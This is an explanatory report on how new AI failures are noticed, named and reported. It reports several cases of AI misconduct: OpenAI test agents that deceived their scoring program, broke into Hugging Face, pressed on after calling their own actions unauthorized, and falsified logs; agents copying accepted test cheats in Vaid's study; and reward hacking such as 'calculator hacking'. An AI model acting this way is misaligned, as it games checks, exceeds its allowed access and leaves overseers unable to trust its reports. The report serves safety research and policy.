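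The phrase "AI psychosis" spread in 2025, before anyone knew how common the problem was. That October, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than half a million people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also said it had consulted more than 170 clinicians while retraining the model to respond better to people in distress. The estimate does not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, since people who already have psychosis use chatbots too. To find out, researchers would have to compare how often delusions begin in heavy chatbot users and in similar people who hardly use chatbots.

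### A failure from the laboratory

Researchers named emergent misalignment before any user had complained of it. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers about a fifth of the time on a selected set of unrelated questions, saying for example that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the training examples said that the user wanted insecure code for a class, so the flawed code alone did not cause it.

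The first evidence of the failure and its name appeared in the same paper, so the recognition lag was close to zero. But an experiment that deliberately trains a model on bad examples cannot show how often the failure happens in products. The immediate response was more research, including studies of whether models that learn to cheat in training become worse in other ways.

### The message board

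In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent is a model that can use tools and take many steps by itself. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. Three outside researchers spent six days at the company investigating the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

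Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and they used the board to share ways of deceiving the program that scored their work. In their written reasoning, they most often said they joined the attack to learn how the scoring worked. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable, and they did not examine how the behavior had arisen in training.

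The first known trace was a note that an agent left on May 12, asking other agents for a missing file. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed agents using a message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security alert led staff to the board again on June 27, but they decided not to stop the evaluation. In early July, the security team rebuilt the affected system, but the people in charge did not know what the other team had seen. The rebuild erased the board, and the agents soon made a new one. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on July 20. Willison (2026) reports that the company found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already canceled them because of the attack.

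As in Holly Jacobs's case, different people each knew about part of the problem, but no one put the parts together, even though all the evidence was in OpenAI's records. When OpenAI later searched those records, it found that unauthorized communication between agents had been increasing during an earlier training run. The failure was therefore already growing when OpenAI listed it as a distinct pattern in August. The company isolated the model responsible, delayed some training and expanded its monitoring.

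### Cheating that spreads

About 90 percent of the agents already active on the board quickly joined the attack. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that they may have needed little encouragement, since agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The high share therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they copied one another.

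Vaid's study can separate the two explanations better because he controlled what many of the agents saw. He ran 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, and preregistered them by recording the design and predictions in advance. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade agents to rig their code to pass the tests and told them to report any impossible task. An agent counted as cheating if its code passed the faulty test by a forbidden method.

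| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing: it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat on an earlier problem | 70% |
| An empty record on an earlier problem | 32% |
| At least one cheating neighbor in a network of 256 agents | 44% |
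| No cheating neighbor in such a network | 2% |

These figures come from several experiments, so only neighboring rows with similar descriptions are comparable. The network result is weaker evidence than the others because Vaid planted the first cheater but did not choose who would have cheating neighbors after that. In the planted records, which are more convincing, adding one accepted cheat raised cheating from 9 to 86 percent in GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent in a newer model.

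The word "accepted" had a large effect. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, despite having no cheat to copy. Agents in teams with an empty record and no such statement cheated in 4 of 68. Warnings from honest agents reduced copying, but much less once the system had accepted a cheat. Of the agents who were warned, 82 percent still copied an accepted cheat, compared with 20 percent when the cheat had no label in the record.

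Some results were more reassuring. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and every task was a programming problem, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often cheating spreads in ordinary use.

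The behavior had been seen before Vaid's work, both in the July break-in and in an episode at DeepMind. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes the DeepMind episode, in which one agent found that it could make a mathematical theorem trivially true by redefining its symbols. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent ones. Vaid showed that an automatic mark of acceptance can cause this kind of spread.

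### Names in dispute

"Hallucination" now means that a model presents something false or invented as fact. Around 2000, computer vision researchers used the word approvingly for software that added plausible detail to blurred faces. It was a neutral trade term before it became the name of a fault, as "pool" was on Wall Street.

Critics of the word "hallucination" say that it means misperceiving something, and language models don't perceive anything. Some prefer "confabulation", the psychiatric term for filling gaps in memory with invented material. In 2024 three philosophers at the University of Glasgow argued for "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is speech produced without concern for the truth. These words don't help much in sorting cases. It is more useful to say which facts the model got wrong, as studies of legal research do. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj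 and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which general-purpose models gave false answers to 58 to 88 percent of checkable questions about American federal court cases. Two specialized legal tools each gave false answers to more than 17 percent of queries.

The dispute over "AI psychosis" has more practical consequences, because the term sounds like a diagnosis. Psychosis usually involves other symptoms besides delusions, such as hearing voices or disordered thinking. James MacCabe, who studies psychosis at King's College London, has argued that the reported cases mostly involve delusions alone. The name also implies that the chatbot caused the illness, which researchers still need to find out. "Delusions associated with chatbot use" is clumsier, but a doctor could record it without deciding the cause.

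### Can an AI system do wrong?

A sycophant flatters someone powerful to gain an advantage. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) objects to calling language models sycophantic on the grounds that they have no interests or idea of advantage, and that the word encourages people to think of them as social actors. "Complacent" is not an obvious improvement, since it also describes a human attitude. The objection barely weakens the measurements, but it matters more when people assign blame. Sharma and colleagues counted answers that matched a user's view at the expense of truth, which doesn't require knowing anything about motives.

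In several of these categories, any blame falls on a person. When ChatGPT invented court cases in *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal court penalized the lawyers who had cited them. An applicant who plants instructions in a CV is trying to deceive an employer. But Khodayari and colleagues found that site operators had written about 80 percent of the injections in their search of the web. Thousands of the injections were meant to protect content or detect bots, and some of these are closer to security measures than to fraud.

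The Hugging Face attack is the hardest case because no human planned it. One agent wrote that its actions were "arguably unauthorized" and continued. From a person, that would be strong evidence of intent. Michael Coscia's plan for spoofing was also visible in his software, but he had commissioned it to carry out his own plan. As Vaid notes, a model's written reasoning may also leave out what caused its behavior, so it is less reliable evidence than a trader's email.

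It is unsettled whether an AI system can intend anything in the sense that matters for blame, but people can classify its failures without answering that question. Companies can still be at fault if they release a model without testing for a known failure or let an evaluation continue after an alert, because this is human conduct that people can judge by ordinary standards of care. "Failure" is the safer word for what the system did, as long as people don't use it to avoid asking who should have prevented it.

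### Did any name come early?

| Failure | First known trace | Name | How common when named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward hacking | By 1994 | By 2016 | Not measured |
| Prompt injection | May 2022 | September 2022 | Few known attacks, but a widespread weakness |
| Sycophancy | 2022 | 2021 | Not measured; in all five assistants tested by 2023 |
| Delusions in long conversations | By 2025 | 2025 | Not measured |
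| Emergent misalignment | 2025 | 2025 | Known only from experiments |
| Unauthorized communication between agents | May 2026 | August 2026 | Already increasing in one company's training |

Sycophancy is the strongest example of an AI failure named early. Cotra used the word before ChatGPT existed and about a year before the first known measurement. The models of 2021 may already have been sycophantic, but few people were using them. Prompt injection also had a name before many attackers had a reason to try it. Emergent misalignment may be another example, though nobody can be sure until someone measures it in products.

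Naming these failures early did not prevent the harm. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy four years after Cotra's warning, and reward hacking helped cause the Hugging Face break-in ten years after Amodei and his co-authors listed it. Most of the delay in recognizing sexual harassment came before it had a name, whereas more of the delay with these AI failures came between the name and an adequate response.

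Researchers were quickest to name failures that one person could produce in a few minutes. They were slower to name two that a short test of a single model would have missed: delusions, which can take weeks of conversation to develop, and the message board, which appeared only when many agents were running on the same system.

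## Ways of finding AI failures that have no name yet

Suppose a chatbot fails in some new and harmful way once in every 100,000 conversations. If the company runs 10,000 test conversations before releasing it, it has a little under a 10 percent chance of seeing the failure at least once (1 − 0.99999^10,000). To raise that chance to 95 percent, it would need about 300,000 conversations.

After release, the chatbot has ten million conversations a day, so the failure happens about 100 times a day. If users report 1 percent of these cases, the company gets one report a day. Suppose it also gets 2,000 complaints a day about other things, and a reviewer reads a random tenth of all reports and complaints. She will see the new failure about once every ten days, so her third case will take a month on average. By then the failure will have happened about 3,000 times, and she will have read about 6,000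 other complaints.

These figures are a best case, because they apply only if whoever grades the conversations always recognizes the failure. If the grader notices it only one time in five, the chance of catching it before release falls to about 2 percent. The test conversations must also resemble real ones in length and subject.

A rare failure may be common in a small part of the traffic. For example, a failure that occurs in one of every 100,000 conversations might occur only when people ask about their medication. If one conversation in a thousand is about medication, the failure occurs in one of every 100 of those. About 300 tests about medication would probably find it, but somebody would have to guess the subject first.

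### Databases built from news

In 2018 Sean McGregor began work on what became the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems did harm. He thought companies were repeating one another's mistakes because they had no shared record of them like the one the aviation industry keeps. Anyone can submit a case, usually with a news article. Editors decide whether it meets the database's definition of an incident and whether it belongs with an incident they have already listed.

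The database can show that a known problem is spreading. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, mentions that the *Guardian* used the database's analysis to report that deepfake fraud had reached an "industrial scale". Discovering a new kind of failure is harder, because most cases reach the editors only after a reporter has found them newsworthy. The hypothetical chatbot could fail 100 times a day without any reporter writing about it. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, write that such databases often lack the information needed to prevent a repeat. They also point out that most of the top contributors to McGregor's database come from civil society, not from the companies that hold the details.

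None of the failures with established names seems to have got its name from the database, but it collects hundreds of cases in one place where an outsider can compare them. Some earlier wrongs were discovered through this kind of comparison.

### Reports of harm in medicine and aviation

Adverse event reporting is a standing system that collects reports of harm after a product's release and searches them for patterns. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system for AI. Its designers would have to decide which events to cover, what a report must contain, who must or may send one and how soon, who can read it, and what penalties and protections apply.

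American drug regulation is the main model for these methods. In 1937 more than 100 people died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that its maker had never tested for safety. The next year Congress required evidence of safety before a drug could be sold, and in 1962 it required companies to report harmful reactions after sale. Today manufacturers must report these reactions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and doctors and patients can report them voluntarily.

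Suppose 50 of the 1,000 reports about a new drug mention liver failure, compared with 1,000 of the 100,000 reports about all other drugs. That is 5 percent of the new drug's reports and 1 percent of the rest, so somebody should investigate. The drug may not be the cause, since doctors may prescribe it to patients whose livers were already weak. But the comparison can reveal a problem nobody predicted, and Gailmard and her colleagues stress that the FDA can watch for risks it has not specified in advance.

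The comparison works because doctors already have the term "liver failure", so the system can discover new links between a drug and a known illness. An AI harm may itself be unfamiliar, so people would describe it in many different ways, and a computer counting terms would miss it.

Someone also has to investigate the reports. In 1998 academic researchers and regulators set up a project called RADAR, which examined individual cases of suspected drug reactions. It found reactions to cancer drugs and anticoagulants that clinical trials and routine reporting had missed, and the FDA changed some drug labels as a result. This is the best evidence that adverse event reporting can uncover new kinds of harm, although the researchers who followed up the cases deserve part of the credit.

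Aviation also uses reports of near misses. Pilots and other aviation workers can confidentially report a dangerous mistake to a system run by NASA, and in return they get some protection from penalties such as losing their flying certificates. Investigators can then learn from mistakes that nearly caused a crash without waiting for a crash to happen.

Asking several groups of people also helps. Wei and Heim cite a study of an emergency room in which staff identified most of the new incidents, but patients, their families and the hospital's risk managers identified others. Another study estimated that 91 percent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife were reported to the American aviation authorities. AI companies should expect a much lower rate, because a bird can leave a dent in a plane, but a user whom a chatbot has flattered into a bad decision may never connect the decision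 to the flattery.

Gailmard and her colleagues acknowledge that people can report an adverse event only if they recognize it, and that a regulator can infer little about risk from the number of reports without knowing how many people use the system. They recommend requiring reports only for a narrow set of severe events at first, with voluntary reporting for milder ones. That would suit an agency with a small staff. But the narrow set would cover only harms that somebody has already imagined, so the "unknown unknowns" of their title would have to come mostly from the voluntary reports.

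### Flaws reported by outsiders

In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that AI companies should make it much easier for outsiders to report flaws in their systems, including flaws that have not yet hurt anyone. A researcher would report a flaw to the developer on a standard form, and a coordinating body would pass the report to other developers whose models might share the flaw. Because terms of service often forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, companies would also promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts for testing in good faith.

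Outsiders have found and disclosed at least one new category of AI failure, prompt injection. Other developers heard nothing about it for four months, during which a coordinating body could have warned them. Software security has such a body. After a worm disrupted much of the early internet in 1988, the Defense Department's research agency and Carnegie Mellon University created a center that coordinates the response to newly discovered weaknesses.

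More often, an outsider finds a new way to trigger a known problem. In 2023, for instance, researchers discovered that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it print passages from its training data, including people's contact details. Specialists already knew that language models memorize some of their training data, but not that this request would extract it from ChatGPT.

Outsiders can test only what a company lets them use. They could not have found the message board where OpenAI's agents planned their attack on Hugging Face, because the agents ran on the company's internal systems.

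### Searching real conversations

Companies hold the records in which a new failure would first appear, but they can't have people read ten million conversations a day, and users would not want them to. In December 2024, Anthropic described a system called Clio that lets analysts study conversations without reading them. A model summarizes each conversation, leaving out private details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model titles and describes each group. Analysts see only groups above a minimum size, so that nobody can pick out an individual user.

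Clio is promising for finding unnamed problems because nobody has to give it a list of categories in advance. It helped Anthropic discover a network of accounts producing spam for search engines. The pattern across accounts broke the rules even though no single conversation did, much as individually harmless messages can add up to stalking. But spam was an old problem, so this was a new case of a known kind of wrongdoing.

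Clio's privacy protections limit how rare a failure it can find. Its first large study covered a million conversations, and a failure that occurs once in 100,000 would appear in about ten of them, possibly too few to form a group. Clio also groups conversations by subject, so if a chatbot flattered people about their poems, business plans and medical theories, those failures would be scattered across separate groups. Analysts could ask the model to summarize what went wrong in each conversation instead of what it was about, but then they would depend on the model to recognize a failure.

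OpenAI has used real conversations to test models before release. For the production evaluations it described in December 2025, it removes identifying details from past ChatGPT conversations and deletes the last answer in each. The new model writes its own answer, and another model grades it. Real requests are more varied than those test writers invent, and they make a model less likely to detect that it is being tested.

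Before OpenAI released GPT-5.1, these tests revealed a new variety of reward hacking. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. A training error had rewarded it simply for using the browser. OpenAI called the behavior "calculator hacking".

Replaying old conversations with a new model misses some failures too. The user's earlier messages are responses to the old model, so the test can't show where a whole conversation with the new one would lead. It also leaves out anything people will do only once a more capable model makes it possible.

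### Agents that audit other models

An automated auditing agent is a model that tests another model by talking to it. Anthropic released Petri, a tool of this kind, in October 2025. A researcher gives the agent a short written instruction to test, for example, whether the other model will deceive its employer. The agent invents a situation, plays the user, supplies fake documents and tool results, and adjusts its approach to what the other model does. A third model then scores the conversation for qualities such as deception and flattery.

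Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models with 111 instructions. Some models tried to alert outsiders to apparent wrongdoing at a fictional company, occasionally even when the conduct was harmless, such as releasing clean water into the ocean. Researchers already knew that models sometimes reported wrongdoing, but the test newly showed how poorly some models judged what deserved a report.

Researchers can test such agents by hiding a flaw in a model and seeing whether they find it. In July 2025, an Anthropic agent identified the hidden flaw in 13 percent of its attempts, and in 42 percent when another agent combined the results of many investigations. Newer models probably do better, but the test is easier than the real problem because the agent knew there was something to find.

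Auditing agents are cheap enough to run thousands of long conversations, so they should be able to find failures that short tests miss. But they look where the researcher tells them to, and the scoring model rates each conversation on a fixed list of qualities. A surprising conversation could get ordinary scores on all of them, so nobody would read it.

### When the form has no box for it

A company's complaint form might offer four choices: wrong information, offensive content, privacy, and technical fault. Suppose a woman writes in because her brother has stopped sleeping and says the chatbot has chosen him for a mission. If she ticks "wrong information", the company would count her complaint as a factual error in its monthly statistics. Carmita Wood's "personal reasons" for leaving Cornell hid her complaint in much the same way.

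An open text field would preserve her account of the lost sleep and the mission, even though neither she nor the company had a term for them, and someone could find her report years later. Free text does take longer to read, and it often contains private information about other people. Companies can have a model read it first, but a model that must choose from the same four categories will lose the same information.

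An "other" box prevents some misclassifications, and a rise in its use can be a warning. If "other" grows from 4 to 9 percent of complaints in two months while the form stays the same, the company should read those complaints. It should also read some of the rest, since the woman might have ticked "wrong information" even with an "other" box.

Periodic re-sorting finds reports that people have misfiled. Once reviewers suspect a new category, they apply its definition to all the old reports. This shows when the first known case arrived and whether the failure is becoming more common. Without re-sorting, the failure will seem to have begun in the month the company added the category to its form.

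Legislators sometimes revise reporting categories too. California has amended its data breach law several times to cover kinds of information it originally left out, such as fingerprints and other biometric data.

Standard categories are still necessary, because nobody could combine reports from different companies without them. The safest arrangement is to store each report's original description permanently and let reviewers change its category.

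### What companies must report

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents". Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the three laws define the term identically. The table compares the California and New York laws with the European Union's AI Act and two bills in Congress.

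| Law or bill | What counts as reportable | Deadline | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; deception of the developer that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same incidents, or a reasonable belief that one has occurred | 72 hours | In force from January 1, 2027 |
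| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental-rights law | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| H.R. 9333 | Flaws, with or without harm | None, because reporting is voluntary | Bill |
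| H.R. 9477 | Listed dangerous behaviors and security failures | 7 days | Bill |

The American state laws define a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, which is reportable only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to produce it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

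The Hugging Face attack was an early test of this definition. In July 2026, Arnold and Llerena doubted that OpenAI had to report it, mainly because a break-in with no injuries and limited financial damage does not clearly indicate a greater risk of mass death. On August 10, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Later that month, outside investigators reported that agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. This strengthens the evidence of deception, but the definition still requires catastrophic risk.

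Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents in which their agents entered other organizations' systems, and California's law did not cover those either. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the law.

Arnold and Llerena object that companies often can't tell whether a model was deceptive, or what an incident implies about risk, until someone has investigated. The laws therefore make companies answer those questions before they have to report anything. Arnold and Llerena would instead require companies to report whatever is most likely to change the government's understanding of AI risks, including unexpected behavior.

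"Unexpected" is a sensible criterion for finding unnamed failures because nobody has to list them first, but it is vague. A company could say that nothing surprised it and report nothing, and it would be unfair to impose a large fine for misjudging what counts as surprising. Arnold and Llerena partly address this by letting regulators refine the definition over time and by asking for only light reports on most events. A proposed program for the American military has more concrete criteria. According to Mondaq's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*, it would cover any AI system that operates outside its approved limits or could foreseeably cause unintended harm.

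Europe's definition of a serious incident also depends mostly on harm, but is broader. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the AI Act gives companies five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, including cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights elsewhere. That wording comes closer to describing the Hugging Face attack than anything in the state laws.

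The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) has the broadest definition of a flaw: a set of conditions or behaviors that allows the violation of "an explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw need not involve harm or malice. The word "implicit" is useful because it covers conduct that nobody thought to forbid. Under the bill, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop common definitions and a national database, and would have to consider how to add new categories later. A definition this broad could attract many trivial reports, although the bill asks for ways to rank flaws by severity. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September 2026.

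Even when companies report, outsiders may learn little. CalMatters (2025) notes that the public cannot obtain California's reports through records requests. The governor and legislators can see them, possibly with trade secrets removed, and the state must publish a summary each year from 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) says that New York's reports are also exempt from its public records law. Edwin Sutherland could count corporate offenses because the decisions were public. If three states each receive one report of the same new failure and cannot see each other's reports, nobody will know that there are three. Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) suggests that states exchange reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

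### Why companies keep incidents to themselves

McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would build their own incident collections and share them with his, but eight years after he started, few had. He attributes the companies' reluctance to liability. An injured person who sues has to prove harm, and can demand to see the company's incident reports, which are by definition records of harm. An engineer's frank account of what went wrong, and why, may therefore be the best evidence against her employer.

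He thinks the danger is growing. In March 2026 a jury ordered Meta and Google to pay damages in a case about social media addiction, and the parties to roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits were waiting for the result. Plaintiffs have also begun to sue AI companies over allegedly defective chatbots. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue the developers.

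OpenAI's experience will not encourage other companies to disclose incidents. It announced in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and California sued it in November. The state's attorney general called the attack one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). A cautious lawyer might conclude that a company with fewer known incidents is safer in court, though silence might not have protected OpenAI for long, since Hugging Face had already detected and publicly disclosed the attack.

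McGregor explains the lack of voluntary sharing well. His explanation is a weaker argument against compulsory reporting, and he doesn't use it as one. Drug companies face constant lawsuits and still have to report adverse reactions to a publicly searchable database. According to the comparison by Gailmard and her colleagues, that system legally protects health care providers' voluntary reports but not manufacturers' compulsory ones. Liability also gives companies a reason to look for failures before anyone gets hurt.

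Governments face a different difficulty because powerful companies have reason to resist the collection of data on harm from ordinary use, which could increase their liability. McGregor notes that the Consumer Product Safety Commission's authority to publish information about dangerous products is still contested. By contrast, governments have collected reports of software vulnerabilities for decades, and both companies and their customers benefit when someone fixes one. McGregor therefore advises governments to begin with AI security incidents, label them clearly as such, and broaden their collections later.

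Starting with a collection of security failures is probably quickest. It would include prompt injection and the Hugging Face attack, but leave out sycophancy and the delusions associated with chatbots, because they involve no attacker. If governments never broadened their collections, they would have good data only on security failures, which companies least mind reporting.

### Protecting reports and the people who make them

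McGregor recommends that companies collect incidents internally and have lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing liability. An engineer might then be told to limit how long a chatbot discusses one theory with a user, but not about the person whose illness prompted the limit. This could make products safer fairly quickly, but it could also remove the details someone would need to see that two cases were alike. The food manufacturer that told its chemist not to write "fraudulent" was managing the same legal risk.

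Protected reporting would let companies write more frankly. Gailmard and her colleagues suggest shielding a company from punitive enforcement if it reports promptly and openly, unless it was willfully negligent or guilty of misconduct. This protection would hurt victims if it also kept evidence out of their lawsuits. A legislature could reduce that harm by protecting only the report and leaving the underlying logs and messages available to courts. But the company would then have less to gain from reporting, because a good lawyer could reconstruct much of the report from the logs.

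Wei and Heim doubt that one system can serve both learning and punishment. A company will not volunteer its mistakes to an agency that may fine it for them. They suggest separate systems, such as a confidential one in which companies share lessons and another through which citizens' complaints can lead to an audit. H.R. 9477 would combine the two purposes. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*, the bill would keep reports from the public but let the Secretary of Commerce use them to enforce the law, and it would impose penalties of up to $2 million per violation for failing to report. Companies would then probably report little beyond what the law clearly requires.

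Some failures become known only because an employee speaks up. California protects certain AI company employees who report dangers, but Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* points out that the state's law excludes contractors, outside auditors and employees whose work does not directly address critical safety risks. The final version of New York's law has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

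These limits matter for new kinds of failure because the first person to see one may work in customer support or maintain the servers, and may be unable to say how serious it is. An OpenAI employee who was uneasy about the agents' message board in late May 2026 would have had trouble showing that it threatened 50 lives or $1 billion in property. A broader law could protect anyone who in good faith reports something they do not understand. Regulators would then receive more mistaken reports, and companies might respond by letting fewer employees see the logs.
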